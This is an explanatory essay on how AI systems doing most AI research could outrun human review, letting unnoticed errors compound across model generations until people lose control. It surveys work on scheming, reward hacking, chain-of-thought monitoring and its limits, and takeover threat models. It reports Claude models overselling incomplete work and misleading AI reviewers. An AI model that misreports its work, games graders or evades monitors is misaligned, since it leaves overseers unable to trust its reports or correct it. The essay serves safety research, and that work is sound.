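# Loss of control when AI research runs faster than human review

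## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use AI systems to build the next AI systems. The systems write code, run experiments and report results, often faster than people can read, question and correct their work. Some researchers argue that this difference in pace could cause people to lose control of the technology even if no AI system tried to take it. In their argument the problem starts with ordinary mistakes, whereas much of the writing on AI risk assumes a system that hides its aims and resists correction.

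The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems come to do most of the research and engineering that goes into new AI systems.
2. This research runs many times faster than it did when people did all of it.
3. Human review of the research does not speed up by the same factor.
4. Some mistakes pass review, and later work builds on them before anyone notices.
5. Past some point, people can no longer find the mistakes or reverse their effects.

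If all five hold, people end up unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems. The argument concerns the consequences of the speed-up, not its timing or size.

Slow review alone would not produce this outcome. If a person had to approve all work before it could proceed, slow review would simply slow the research. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company, which develops the Claude models, as the volume of code grew. Such a bottleneck protects people for as long as the developer tolerates it. The fourth premise therefore includes a claim about institutions as well as machines, that developers under competitive pressure will let work go forward that nobody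 has properly examined.

The fifth premise is probably the hardest to establish. Developers can in principle go back to saved copies of old models and code, but they must first know that something went wrong and roughly when. They must also be willing to discard everything built since.

The main replies to the argument each target a different premise. Slower development would weaken the second premise. AI-assisted understanding, which uses AI to summarise, criticise, explain or verify AI work for human reviewers, would weaken the third. Staged review, which holds work at each stage until a named check is complete, would weaken the fourth.

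### How one model helps to build the next

A large language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a program feeds the network enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions of the next piece of text. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another AI system) scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes down the model's final behaviour in advance. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

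Developers therefore have to test a model to learn what they have made. Capability is fairly easy to test by giving the model problems with known answers and counting the successes. Alignment, the degree to which a model tries to do what people intend, is much harder to test because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that researchers instead rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, studies of other models deliberately given a flaw, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge what all these studies together imply about the real model, and that overall judgment is the safety assessment.

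A model that passes is then used for work that includes developing its successor. Anthropic divides building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training run) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Claude now writes most of the new code in the company's codebase, and it can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

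Bowkis and colleagues outline the resulting chain, in which each agent is one model generation. Agent N works with human researchers to help align Agent N+1 and produce the evidence about its safety. If the assessment looks good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that if each step up in capability is small, every generation will be competent to help check the next. The weakness is that a wrong assessment of one generation puts an unsound model to work on the generations that follow.

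People check this work at several points. Engineers review code, though at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Researchers read experimental results and decide what to do about them. People make larger decisions when a model moves from one use to another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (closed computing environments). Before and during use by its own staff, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. When it releases a model to the public, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

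OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation is based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those industries will be difficult.

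People who make higher-level decisions see less of the underlying work. A code reviewer may read every line of a change, but an executive who approves a release reads a safety assessment based on hundreds of such changes and experiments, and has to trust that someone looked at them.

### Losing control with and without resistance

In this argument, oversight means that people check AI work and can correct or stop it based on what they find. This requires oversight time, the calendar time available to examine a result before further work builds on it. If a laboratory used to spend twenty weeks on an advance and now spends four, reviewers have lost four-fifths of that time unless the laboratory waits for them. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight people achieve. An undetected error is a mistake in research or training that passes the checks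 and becomes part of the basis for later work.

Loss of control can happen in two ways. In the more familiar one, a system resists by concealing its aims, evading monitoring or preventing people from shutting it down. The natural defences against this are containment and detection.

In the other form of loss of control, the off switch works and the systems obey, but nobody understands enough to know which instruction to give. Suppose a program for scoring honesty has a flaw that makes it slightly favour confident answers over true ones. Three generations of models train against its scores, and the third writes a replacement program and validates it against the old one. Engineers could halt the work at any time, but the honesty scores look good, so they see no reason to. No model in this example has lied about its aims or fought its overseers.

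The term scheming belongs to the first kind of case. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Under their definition, a non-scheming agent can still show isolated bad behaviour, such as reward hacking, where a model games the score instead of doing the task. The broader term dangerous disposition means a lasting tendency in a model to seek power, deceive its overseers or resist correction.

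The claim that people could lose control "without a single dangerous disposition" means that errors can start to accumulate even if none of the models doing the research has such a disposition. Scheming may still be likely, and the process may well end in a badly aligned model. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways in which automated safety research could fail. Scheming agents could sabotage it. The agents and their human colleagues could fail to find a way to align the next model, but at least know that they had failed. Or the research could contain errors that nobody catches, so that the developer deploys a misaligned model while confident that it is safe. The third failure requires no hostile researcher, human or artificial, but the deployed model may be as dangerous as one that results from sabotage.

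So the two routes can combine, since an unnoticed error can produce the system that later resists. It also follows that proving today's models do not scheme, though valuable, would not weaken the five premises, and that catching a model scheming would do little to confirm them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about loss of control outside the laboratory. It describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation that has kept those systems responsive to human interests. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, whereas the argument here depends on the pace of AI research.

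### The history of the idea

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the core of the argument in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed the belief that a machine must remain under control because people made it. He granted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but argued that they might not do so in time. Criticism of a fast machine could come long after it was relevant, and because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His modest evidence was that checkers programs could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

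Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough, because an operator who has every means of intervening may still lack the information that would show him he needs to. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In his industrial example, a factory set to make as many bottles as possible does so, and bankrupts its owner with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that human understanding would have to keep pace with the machines' performance, and that where it could not, people had better be sure in advance that they had given the machine the right purpose.

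Wiener's machines played games and ran factories, and the British mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of machines that improve machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would never need to make another invention, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The five premises suggest that docility would not be enough, because even a perfectly willing machine could give mistaken advice that nobody could check.

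Good wrote of a single machine that outdoes everyone. Ajeya Cotra described a more gradual process in "AIs accelerating AI research" (2023), a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. Researchers were already handing small tasks to language models. Better models would take on more of the work and bring the next models sooner, until the research community consisted entirely of AI systems working at what she called an inhuman pace. Her post hardly touches on oversight, but the gradual process matters here because researchers who delegate a little more with each generation of models may hand over the research without ever deciding to.

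Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, imagined the equivalent of 100 million human researchers running on a laboratory's computers and compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He thought a millionfold increase in research effort might speed up progress only tenfold, because experiments need computing power, which would remain scarce. He expected the resulting systems to behave in ways that people "couldn't even begin to understand". He also expected automated researchers to spend the equivalent of decades rechecking every line of their code, so the shortage would be of human checking rather than of checking in general. Aschenbrenner opened with Good's famous passage but cut it off before the condition about docility.

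By then the worry was entering company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement among the capabilities the company tracks for risks of severe harm. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces generational improvements in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example).

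OpenAI makes nearly the same argument in brief when it describes the risk at its Critical threshold. It says that new capabilities and new risks could emerge so quickly that "our current oversight practices are insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks", including risks to human control of the system itself. This risk does not require a deceptive model, and the document covers deception and the sabotage of safeguards under a separate heading. OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording dates from April 2025 and may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

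### How Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki put the worry

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because research judgment does not improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. Society then has time to adapt to the AI systems it already has. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results, and human review limits the pace. Anthropic believes things are probably heading this way.

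In the third future, AI systems design and build their own successors at a speed set by computing power. People move most of their effort into overseeing and verifying the work of a growing "virtual lab". Anthropic is least certain about how alignment would fare in this future. The models might find solutions that people have not, or be wise enough to stop if they could not find them. Or the rare misalignment in present models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". People might also lack the tools to tell which of these was happening. This worry is narrower than the one the five premises express, because it begins with misalignment already in the models, while an ordinary mistake in a measuring tool could start the same process.

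Pachocki reaches a similar conclusion on scientific grounds. Developers grow AI more than they design it, he writes, and the results of training become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. No satisfactory theory predicts how a model will apply what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. The ability to check alignment by observation is therefore arguably more important, for now, than the techniques for producing it. OpenAI's main tool for such checks has been to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. Each of these changes makes a hidden motive harder to detect, though they can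 all occur in a model that has none.

Pachocki's essay warns of losing control through inattention, and also of agents that pursue their own objectives and trick or blackmail people into helping. He sees a strong case for building capable, aligned AI as a defence against dangerous AI, so he does not think the answer is simply to stop. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported Pachocki's warning alongside the company's statement that its agents already do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, went further than Pachocki's essay by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

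Pachocki thinks the main difficulty in automating AI research is keeping people involved in the improvement process. He wants scaling to go only as fast as confidence in safety allows, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing that standard. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

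## How unnoticed errors could add up without a scheming AI

One response to the unsolved problem of alignment is to have AI systems work on it, since they could do far more research than people can. Bowkis and colleagues examine this plan, setting aside sabotage by scheming agents to focus on errors that nobody catches. They argue in detail for the fourth premise, that some mistakes pass review and later work builds on them. They reason from how alignment research works and report no experiment of their own, so their case depends on whether each step of that reasoning is sound.

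### What the safety assessment has to achieve

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent in the chain, Agent 0, is not scheming. At each step, the safety assessment estimates the probability that the next model, Agent N+1, is not scheming either. The estimate has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If a developer cleared a hundred models, each with an estimated 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. When a developer relies on an estimate, they can't tell by looking at it whether it is well calibrated.

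Agent N+1 will also do research, so the assessment must cover whether people will be able to judge that research. The assumption of no scheming is therefore safe only for Agent 0. For every later agent, the absence of scheming is a conclusion of earlier research, and an undetected error could make that conclusion wrong.

Early on, people choose the targets and put together the safety assessment, while agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models. Even these tasks require judgment. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Later, agents invent methods and metrics and write more of the assessment, and people judge the results much as a funding body judges the output of a grant.

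### Tasks on which human judgment goes wrong

The argument uses alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still oversee some fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they could not write down the rule they use. Oversight is difficult on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A developer could handle random errors by hiring more reviewers and going with the majority, but if reviewers all lean the same way, adding more only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

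Alignment research involves many such tasks. They include deciding what an honesty test implies about behaviour outside the test, combining many uncertain results into one judgment, and choosing which lines of research deserve more resources.

The evidence that experts can be systematically wrong comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can make the same mistake, but it is little guide to how often alignment researchers do, and Bowkis and colleagues offer no estimate.

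### Errors in single studies and errors in combining them

An individual study may draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. For example, a study might find that a model was truthful in thousands of test conversations and conclude that the model is honest. But telling the truth never put the model at a disadvantage in those conversations, and in real work it sometimes will. If reviewers tend to accept inferences like this, and their approval guides an agent's training, the agent will learn to make them.

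A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is false, all ten stop being good evidence, and the true risk is much higher than the assessment implies. Errors that share a cause, and so make several checks fail together, are called correlated errors.

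Some shared causes of error are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique to read a model's internal activity. Others are harder to find, and which papers are affected together can change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled out that possibility would be wrong at the same time. A developer could try to simplify the assessment by asking an agent to pick out the few studies that matter most, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgment.

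When Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared the problem to the pricing of structured credit before 2008. Analysts had estimated how likely mortgages were to default together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable, but the combined position was disastrously wrong once prices fell. The commenter doubted that better methods of combining the evidence would have helped, since all of it came from the same kind of market. Safety studies could have the same problem if they all examine models too weak to do serious harm.

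### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to be worse.

Training an AI on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's early reports contain arithmetic slips and overstate what a test of one model implies about the next model. Reviewers always penalise the slips but rarely the overstatement. After enough training, the slips are gone and the reports look more trustworthy, but they still overstate what the test implies.

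Agents may also make alien mistakes, which no human researcher would make and reviewers therefore do not look for. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" and save it where the model taking the test can read the file name. This is easy to fix once somebody notices. Writing style could be a subtler leak, because models can recognise the author of a text from clues that people miss. Alien mistakes are a less certain reason to expect unnoticed errors than optimisation pressure, because a strange mistake may also stand out, and people and AI systems with different blind spots could together catch more than either would alone.

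Research by AI is likely to be more correlated than research by people. Ten human groups differ in their training, tools and habits, whereas ten copies of one model share their weights, their training data and the biases of whatever grader scored them. If the model tends to mistake a refusal to answer for honesty, ten studies will repeat the mistake and their agreement will look like confirmation. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues of AI-driven science generally that science catches mistakes because the people who check results are largely independent of the people who produce them, and that a second AI system with the same architecture is not an independent check. Human groups also follow fashions and share datasets, so the difference is one of degree.

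A large volume of research makes correlations between studies harder to see. A reviewer with ten studies can notice that three use the same dataset, but among a thousand, whole groups of studies may depend on one another even though no two look related. She will also be under pressure to read faster.

Finally, people may be unable to evaluate some arguments, because the alignment of a superhuman system could depend on concepts that people do not have. Jeannot points out that grandmasters cannot always explain why a chess engine prefers a move. They trust the move anyway because the engine wins. Suppose an agent argued that its successor was safe based on patterns in the successor's internal activity that people have no names for. People could not follow the argument, and they could not safely test it by deploying the successor and seeing what happened.

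Optimisation pressure seems the strongest of the five. It follows from how developers already train models, and it applies wherever what reviewers approve differs from what is true. Arguments that nobody can follow are predicted to appear in future research, and a developer could refuse to rely on them, though this would slow its work.

### A flawed honesty test across three model generations

Suppose the honesty score in the earlier example, which favours confident answers, comes from a test of several thousand questions. An automated grader compares each answer with a key. Where the key has no entry, the grader judges whether the model is giving a straight answer, and it marks "I am not sure" as evasive. Reviewers check a sample of the scores against the key, find them correct and approve the test. They miss the flaw because it affects only questions without known answers, which their check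 does not cover.

The developer trains Agent 1 to raise its honesty score. Agent 1 learns much that is useful, but it also learns to sound slightly more confident than it should when the evidence is thin. Its honesty score rises, and its performance in coding and mathematics stays the same because a program can check the answers to those tasks. The developer then uses Agent 1 to work on Agent 2.

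Agent 1's habit carries over into its research reports. It calls results established when a cautious researcher would call them suggestive. Agent 2 trains against the same score for longer and picks up the habit more strongly. A careful staff member asks whether the honesty score predicts good behaviour on other tests, and it does, but several of those tests use graders from the same family. The safety assessment for Agent 2 cites five lines of evidence for its honesty, but they overlap so much that together they provide little more support than one would.

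By the time Agent 3 has trained against the score, the questions are too easy, so people ask it to write a harder test. It does so in good faith and validates the new test by checking that it ranks earlier models as the old one did. The rankings match and the reviewers approve. The flaw is now part of the standard for every later model, and no document records it as a decision. The reviewers also depend on reports from a model that understates its uncertainty on the questions they know least about.

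Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to multiply at this last step, because a flaw in a metric that agents write spreads to all the research that optimises against it. Jeannot describes a second channel, in which a flawed result enters the next model's training data and influences the hypotheses and experiments that model proposes.

Adding more reviewers would not necessarily expose the flaw. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on monitors that read only a system's own record. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one, and additional monitors reading the same record could not tell the runs apart either. The paper's everyday example is a reference in a bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists,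 so someone has to search the literature to check it. The proof rules out a record-only monitor that is always right, but it does not establish how often such pairs of runs occur, and a monitor could still be right nearly all the time.

In the honesty example, researchers could easily have obtained the outside information by asking about experiments whose results were due the following month, then counting how often the confident answers were wrong. They had no reason to do this because every number they saw was good.

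*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this pattern, using a simulation that treats alignment testing as natural selection on a population of AI models. Most of the testing strategies ended with models that scored highly but had little of the value the tests were meant to detect. Only a combination of improving evaluators and adaptive tests produced significant gains on all the measures. A simulation follows the rules its builders give it, so this is evidence that the process is coherent, but not that it is happening in laboratories.

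### Why mistakes about alignment can stay hidden

If the researchers' mistake were in the code that feeds text to a model during pretraining, the model's predictions would get worse, benchmark scores would fall short of the forecast, and engineers would look for the cause. The flaw in the honesty test instead raises the score that people are watching.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) explains the difference as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on patients is direct but dangerous, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on patients. Capability research has many tests that are both fairly direct and fairly safe. For example, a developer who wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend funds, then with real ones. Even when nobody can judge a research idea in isolation,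 developers can eventually see whether it raises a benchmark score. The equivalent direct test for alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, which would cause a catastrophe.

Alignment research also needs different evidence from mainstream AI research. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream research rewards good average performance, whereas alignment depends on the worst cases. A model that produces a hundred impressive results and one bad one is still capable, but the bad result may be all that matters for safety.

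Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a real mistake of this sort. Anthropic accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the training reward, and the error went unnoticed across three Claude models. Developers tend to notice a mistake when it causes a problem that somebody sees, and alignment mistakes do this less often than capability mistakes. There are exceptions in both groups. Customers complain about a model that lies about finishing its work, so developers hear of that alignment problem quickly. A capability mistake can go unnoticed when benchmark questions leak into the training data and inflate the scores.

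### Whether capability research speeds up more

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research, because capabilities are easier to measure. Programs can score code, mathematics and reasoning automatically, and a model cannot fake a high level of skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best publicly reported scores rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. By contrast, researchers have trouble even defining qualities such as non-deception and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction), and a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Lermen adds that automated oversight needs an aligned overseer, so slow progress on alignment would also hold back the tools for checking everything else.

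Capability research is messier than this contrast implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that capability researchers also deal with ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether an algorithm has really improved a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) leaves open whether automation would speed up capability research more than safety research, since it could accelerate both.

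*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general version of Lermen's claim. Chen and colleagues gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known alignment failures to fix in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and reward hacking. Each team spent up to 48 hours trying methods and scoring them on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The human researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

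In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, as the plan with Agent N and Agent N+1 requires.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed, and present this as a way around the problem that Bowkis and colleagues raise. The agents can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work autonomously for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, so they expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Lermen's claim is probably right about the parts of alignment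 that have no score, but it is much weaker for the rest.

Undetected errors could accumulate even if both kinds of research sped up equally, so the argument about them does not depend on his claim. If capability research pulled ahead, each error would be more harmful, because the models built on it would be more powerful by the time anybody found it.

### Objections and replies

Research errors cancel out only if they point in different directions. Many do in ordinary science, where one study overstates an effect, another understates it, and the average lands near the truth. If the same were true of AI research, the fourth premise would still hold but would matter much less, because later work would rest on a sound average. But shared models and optimisation pressure both push errors in AI research the same way. For example, an agent that trains on approval has more to gain from overstating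 success than from understating it. Errors with separate causes will still tend to cancel out, and they may well be the majority. How much protection this gives depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, and has to be calculated.

Critics can also point out that physics abandoned the aether, and that later alignment research might expose earlier mistakes in the same way. This challenges the fifth premise, that past some point people can no longer find the mistakes or undo their effects. Bowkis and colleagues reply that iteration corrects a field quickly when its hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well when they are not, as in psychology. In alignment, a developer could also deploy a misaligned model before researchers correct the mistake.

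An optimist could answer that today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, so developers can tolerate many failures and learn from each. That is a good reason to expect steady progress on failures that show up in weak models, but the lessons must also carry over to much stronger ones, and research on whether they do is itself hard to supervise. Faster research would also speed up corrections if AI agents did the rechecking, but those agents would need different blind spots from the ones that made the mistakes. The fifth premise still holds for errors that cause no visible trouble until a model is powerful enough to do serious damage.

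Another LessWrong comment on Bowkis and colleagues questioned whether people would be so trusting. The commenter argued that researchers will know some AI-generated work is poor without knowing which, and so will discount all of it. A million AI-written papers might then move opinion only as much as a few thousand papers by people. There would be a large loss of productivity but only a little false confidence. If this is right, the fourth premise is doubtful, since people would hesitate to build on work they do not trust, and a developer would at least know that it had no reliable solution. But discounting all the work does not help anyone find which result is wrong. A developer would also have to hold back because of a vague doubt while competitors move ahead and all the test scores look good.

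A commenter who works on verifying physical AI systems thought the hard-to-supervise part of the problem was smaller than the paper suggests, because engineers can measure whether tests have covered the situations that matter and whether the system behaved properly in them. The commenter conceded that these measurements would not help combine correlated evidence or show that a test is relevant to alignment.

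Even a well-aligned agent can report only the doubts it has, so it may not tell reviewers about every weakness in its work. If it did, they could go straight to the doubtful parts, and slow review (the third premise) would do less harm. Agent 3 in the honesty example has learned to have too few doubts, and asking it to be candid would not give it the doubts it lacks.

An AI that isn't scheming may still misreport its work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often oversold incomplete work and failed to mention problems, and AI reviewers sometimes believed them. He attributed this to training that rewards the appearance of success, and did not think the models had a coherent hidden goal. When he asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions,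 it typically admitted at once that it had not, which suggests that direct questions can reveal some of the unmentioned problems. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways developers could try to train agents to be more reliable on such tasks. One is to train on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But an agent that perfectly predicts a flawed test has learned its flaw, and measuring whether the skill has carried over requires being able to judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgment into easier pieces for people to check. Some pieces will still require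 difficult judgments, and no existing method recombines correlated pieces satisfactorily. Honest agents would help with errors they can recognise, but the third and fourth premises would still apply to errors that the agents share with their reviewers.

The last objection is that all five premises could be true without leading to catastrophe. Lermen describes a failure from which people could not recover, which begins when poor oversight leaves researchers misinformed. But the harm comes from a system with drives towards self-preservation and power, which feeds people false data, acquires money and computing power, and finally takes over. The argument by Bowkis and colleagues also ends with a misaligned model. If no system has a dangerous disposition, an accumulation of unnoticed errors might lead only to wasted research and disappointing products.

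This objection is largely correct about takeover. The argument explains how a dangerous system could pass its safety assessment, but it does not show that training is likely to produce such a system. Showing that would require separate evidence about how training affects very capable models. Good evidence that training seldom creates dangerous dispositions would rule out much of the catastrophic risk, even if all five premises held. Some risk would remain, because people can also lose control of systems that obey them.

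## Calculating how far review falls behind

Nobody has measured how far human review would fall behind fully automated AI research, but simple models can give rough estimates and show which quantities matter most.

### How much there would be to read

Lermen starts by supposing that 10,000 agents each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. Together they produce 10 million tokens a second, or about 860 billion a day. He compares this with 1,000 people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Each person reads 600,000 words a week, so the group averages about 86 million a day. If one token counts as one word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

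The ratio of agents to readers would grow with the supply of chips. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, capacity would double almost seven times in four years, growing by a factor of about 116. If the number of agents grows at the same rate and the number of readers stays at 1,000, the ratio passes a million to one by September 2030.

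Some of these inputs are generous. The token rate comes from a 400-billion-parameter model running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Lermen assumes that whenever one agent is waiting for an experiment, another uses the idle computing power. But he leaves out better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more agents. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar total from different inputs. It estimates that the computing power needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. With 300,000 copies, that is 3 million words a second, about a third of Lermen's figure. Even if his figure were a hundred times too high, the agents would still write a hundred times as much as 1,000 people could read.

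Adequate review does not require people to read everything an AI agent writes. The head of a research group does not read every notebook, and scientists who rely on a published result have rarely looked at the raw data. Much of what an agent writes, such as abandoned drafts and failed attempts to fix a program, is also of no lasting interest.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a more reasonable standard, under which people can verify a task if an expert can measure the true quality of the finished output within an acceptable delay and budget. An agent might write ten million tokens while making a training program faster, but an engineer can check the result by timing the program and running its tests. Lermen's ratio matters little for work like this, but it matters more when nobody can measure the outcome within those limits and a reviewer needs to know how the agent reached its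 conclusion, as with the hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research.

For that kind of work, reviewers would depend on summaries. Compressing text by a factor of 10,000 would reduce a 100,000-word book to ten words, and another AI system would have to choose them. Lermen mentions a Google DeepMind proposal to arrange automated monitors in layers, where monitors that use little compute pass uncertain cases up to more capable ones. This would save a lot of reading, but a lower-layer monitor that was confidently wrong would not pass the case up.

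The number of judgments people have to make is probably a better measure of their workload than the number of words. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a set of small decisions, some of which are new to the agent and need human judgment. The effort of specifying, checking and correcting the work grows with the size of the task, and Liang finds no intermediate case in which human effort grows, but more slowly than the task.

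Suppose, as an invented figure, that one conclusion in every 100 million tokens is important enough for later work to depend on it. Lermen's agents would reach about 10,000 such conclusions a day, and his 1,000 readers would have a little over half an hour for each, which is tight but feasible. Unless the laboratory hired reviewers as fast as it added agents, four years of growth at his rate would reduce that time to about 20 seconds.

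### How many model generations inherit an error

An unnoticed error does more damage the more models a developer builds on it. The formula below illustrates how speed affects this. Its values are assumptions, so the result is not a forecast.

Let g be the number of months a model generation takes at the old pace, s the speed-up, and d the number of months it takes to notice an error. A generation now takes g / s months, so the number of generations built on the error is about

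d ÷ (g / s) = d × s / g.

If g is 12 months and d is 2 months, the figure at the old pace (s = 1) is 0.17, so an error that arose at a random point in the cycle would have a one-in-six chance of reaching the next generation before anyone noticed it. With a tenfold speed-up, a generation takes 1.2 months and the figure is 1.7. Every error would then reach at least one new generation, and two-thirds would reach two. The break-even point is s = g / d, here a speed-up of six, at which an error typically reaches one full generation.

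Faster research also introduces errors more often. If each generation introduced six errors that passed the checks, people would be working with an average of one unnoticed error at the old pace and ten at the faster pace.

The three main replies change different parts of the calculation:

| Case | Speed-up | Months to notice | Generations built on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
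| Automated research | 10 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Slower development | 5 | 2 | 0.83 |
| AI help with checking | 10 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Slower development and AI help | 5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| One-month staged review that finds the error | 5.5 | Found at the check | 0 |
| One-month staged review that misses the error | 5.5 | 2 | 0.91 |

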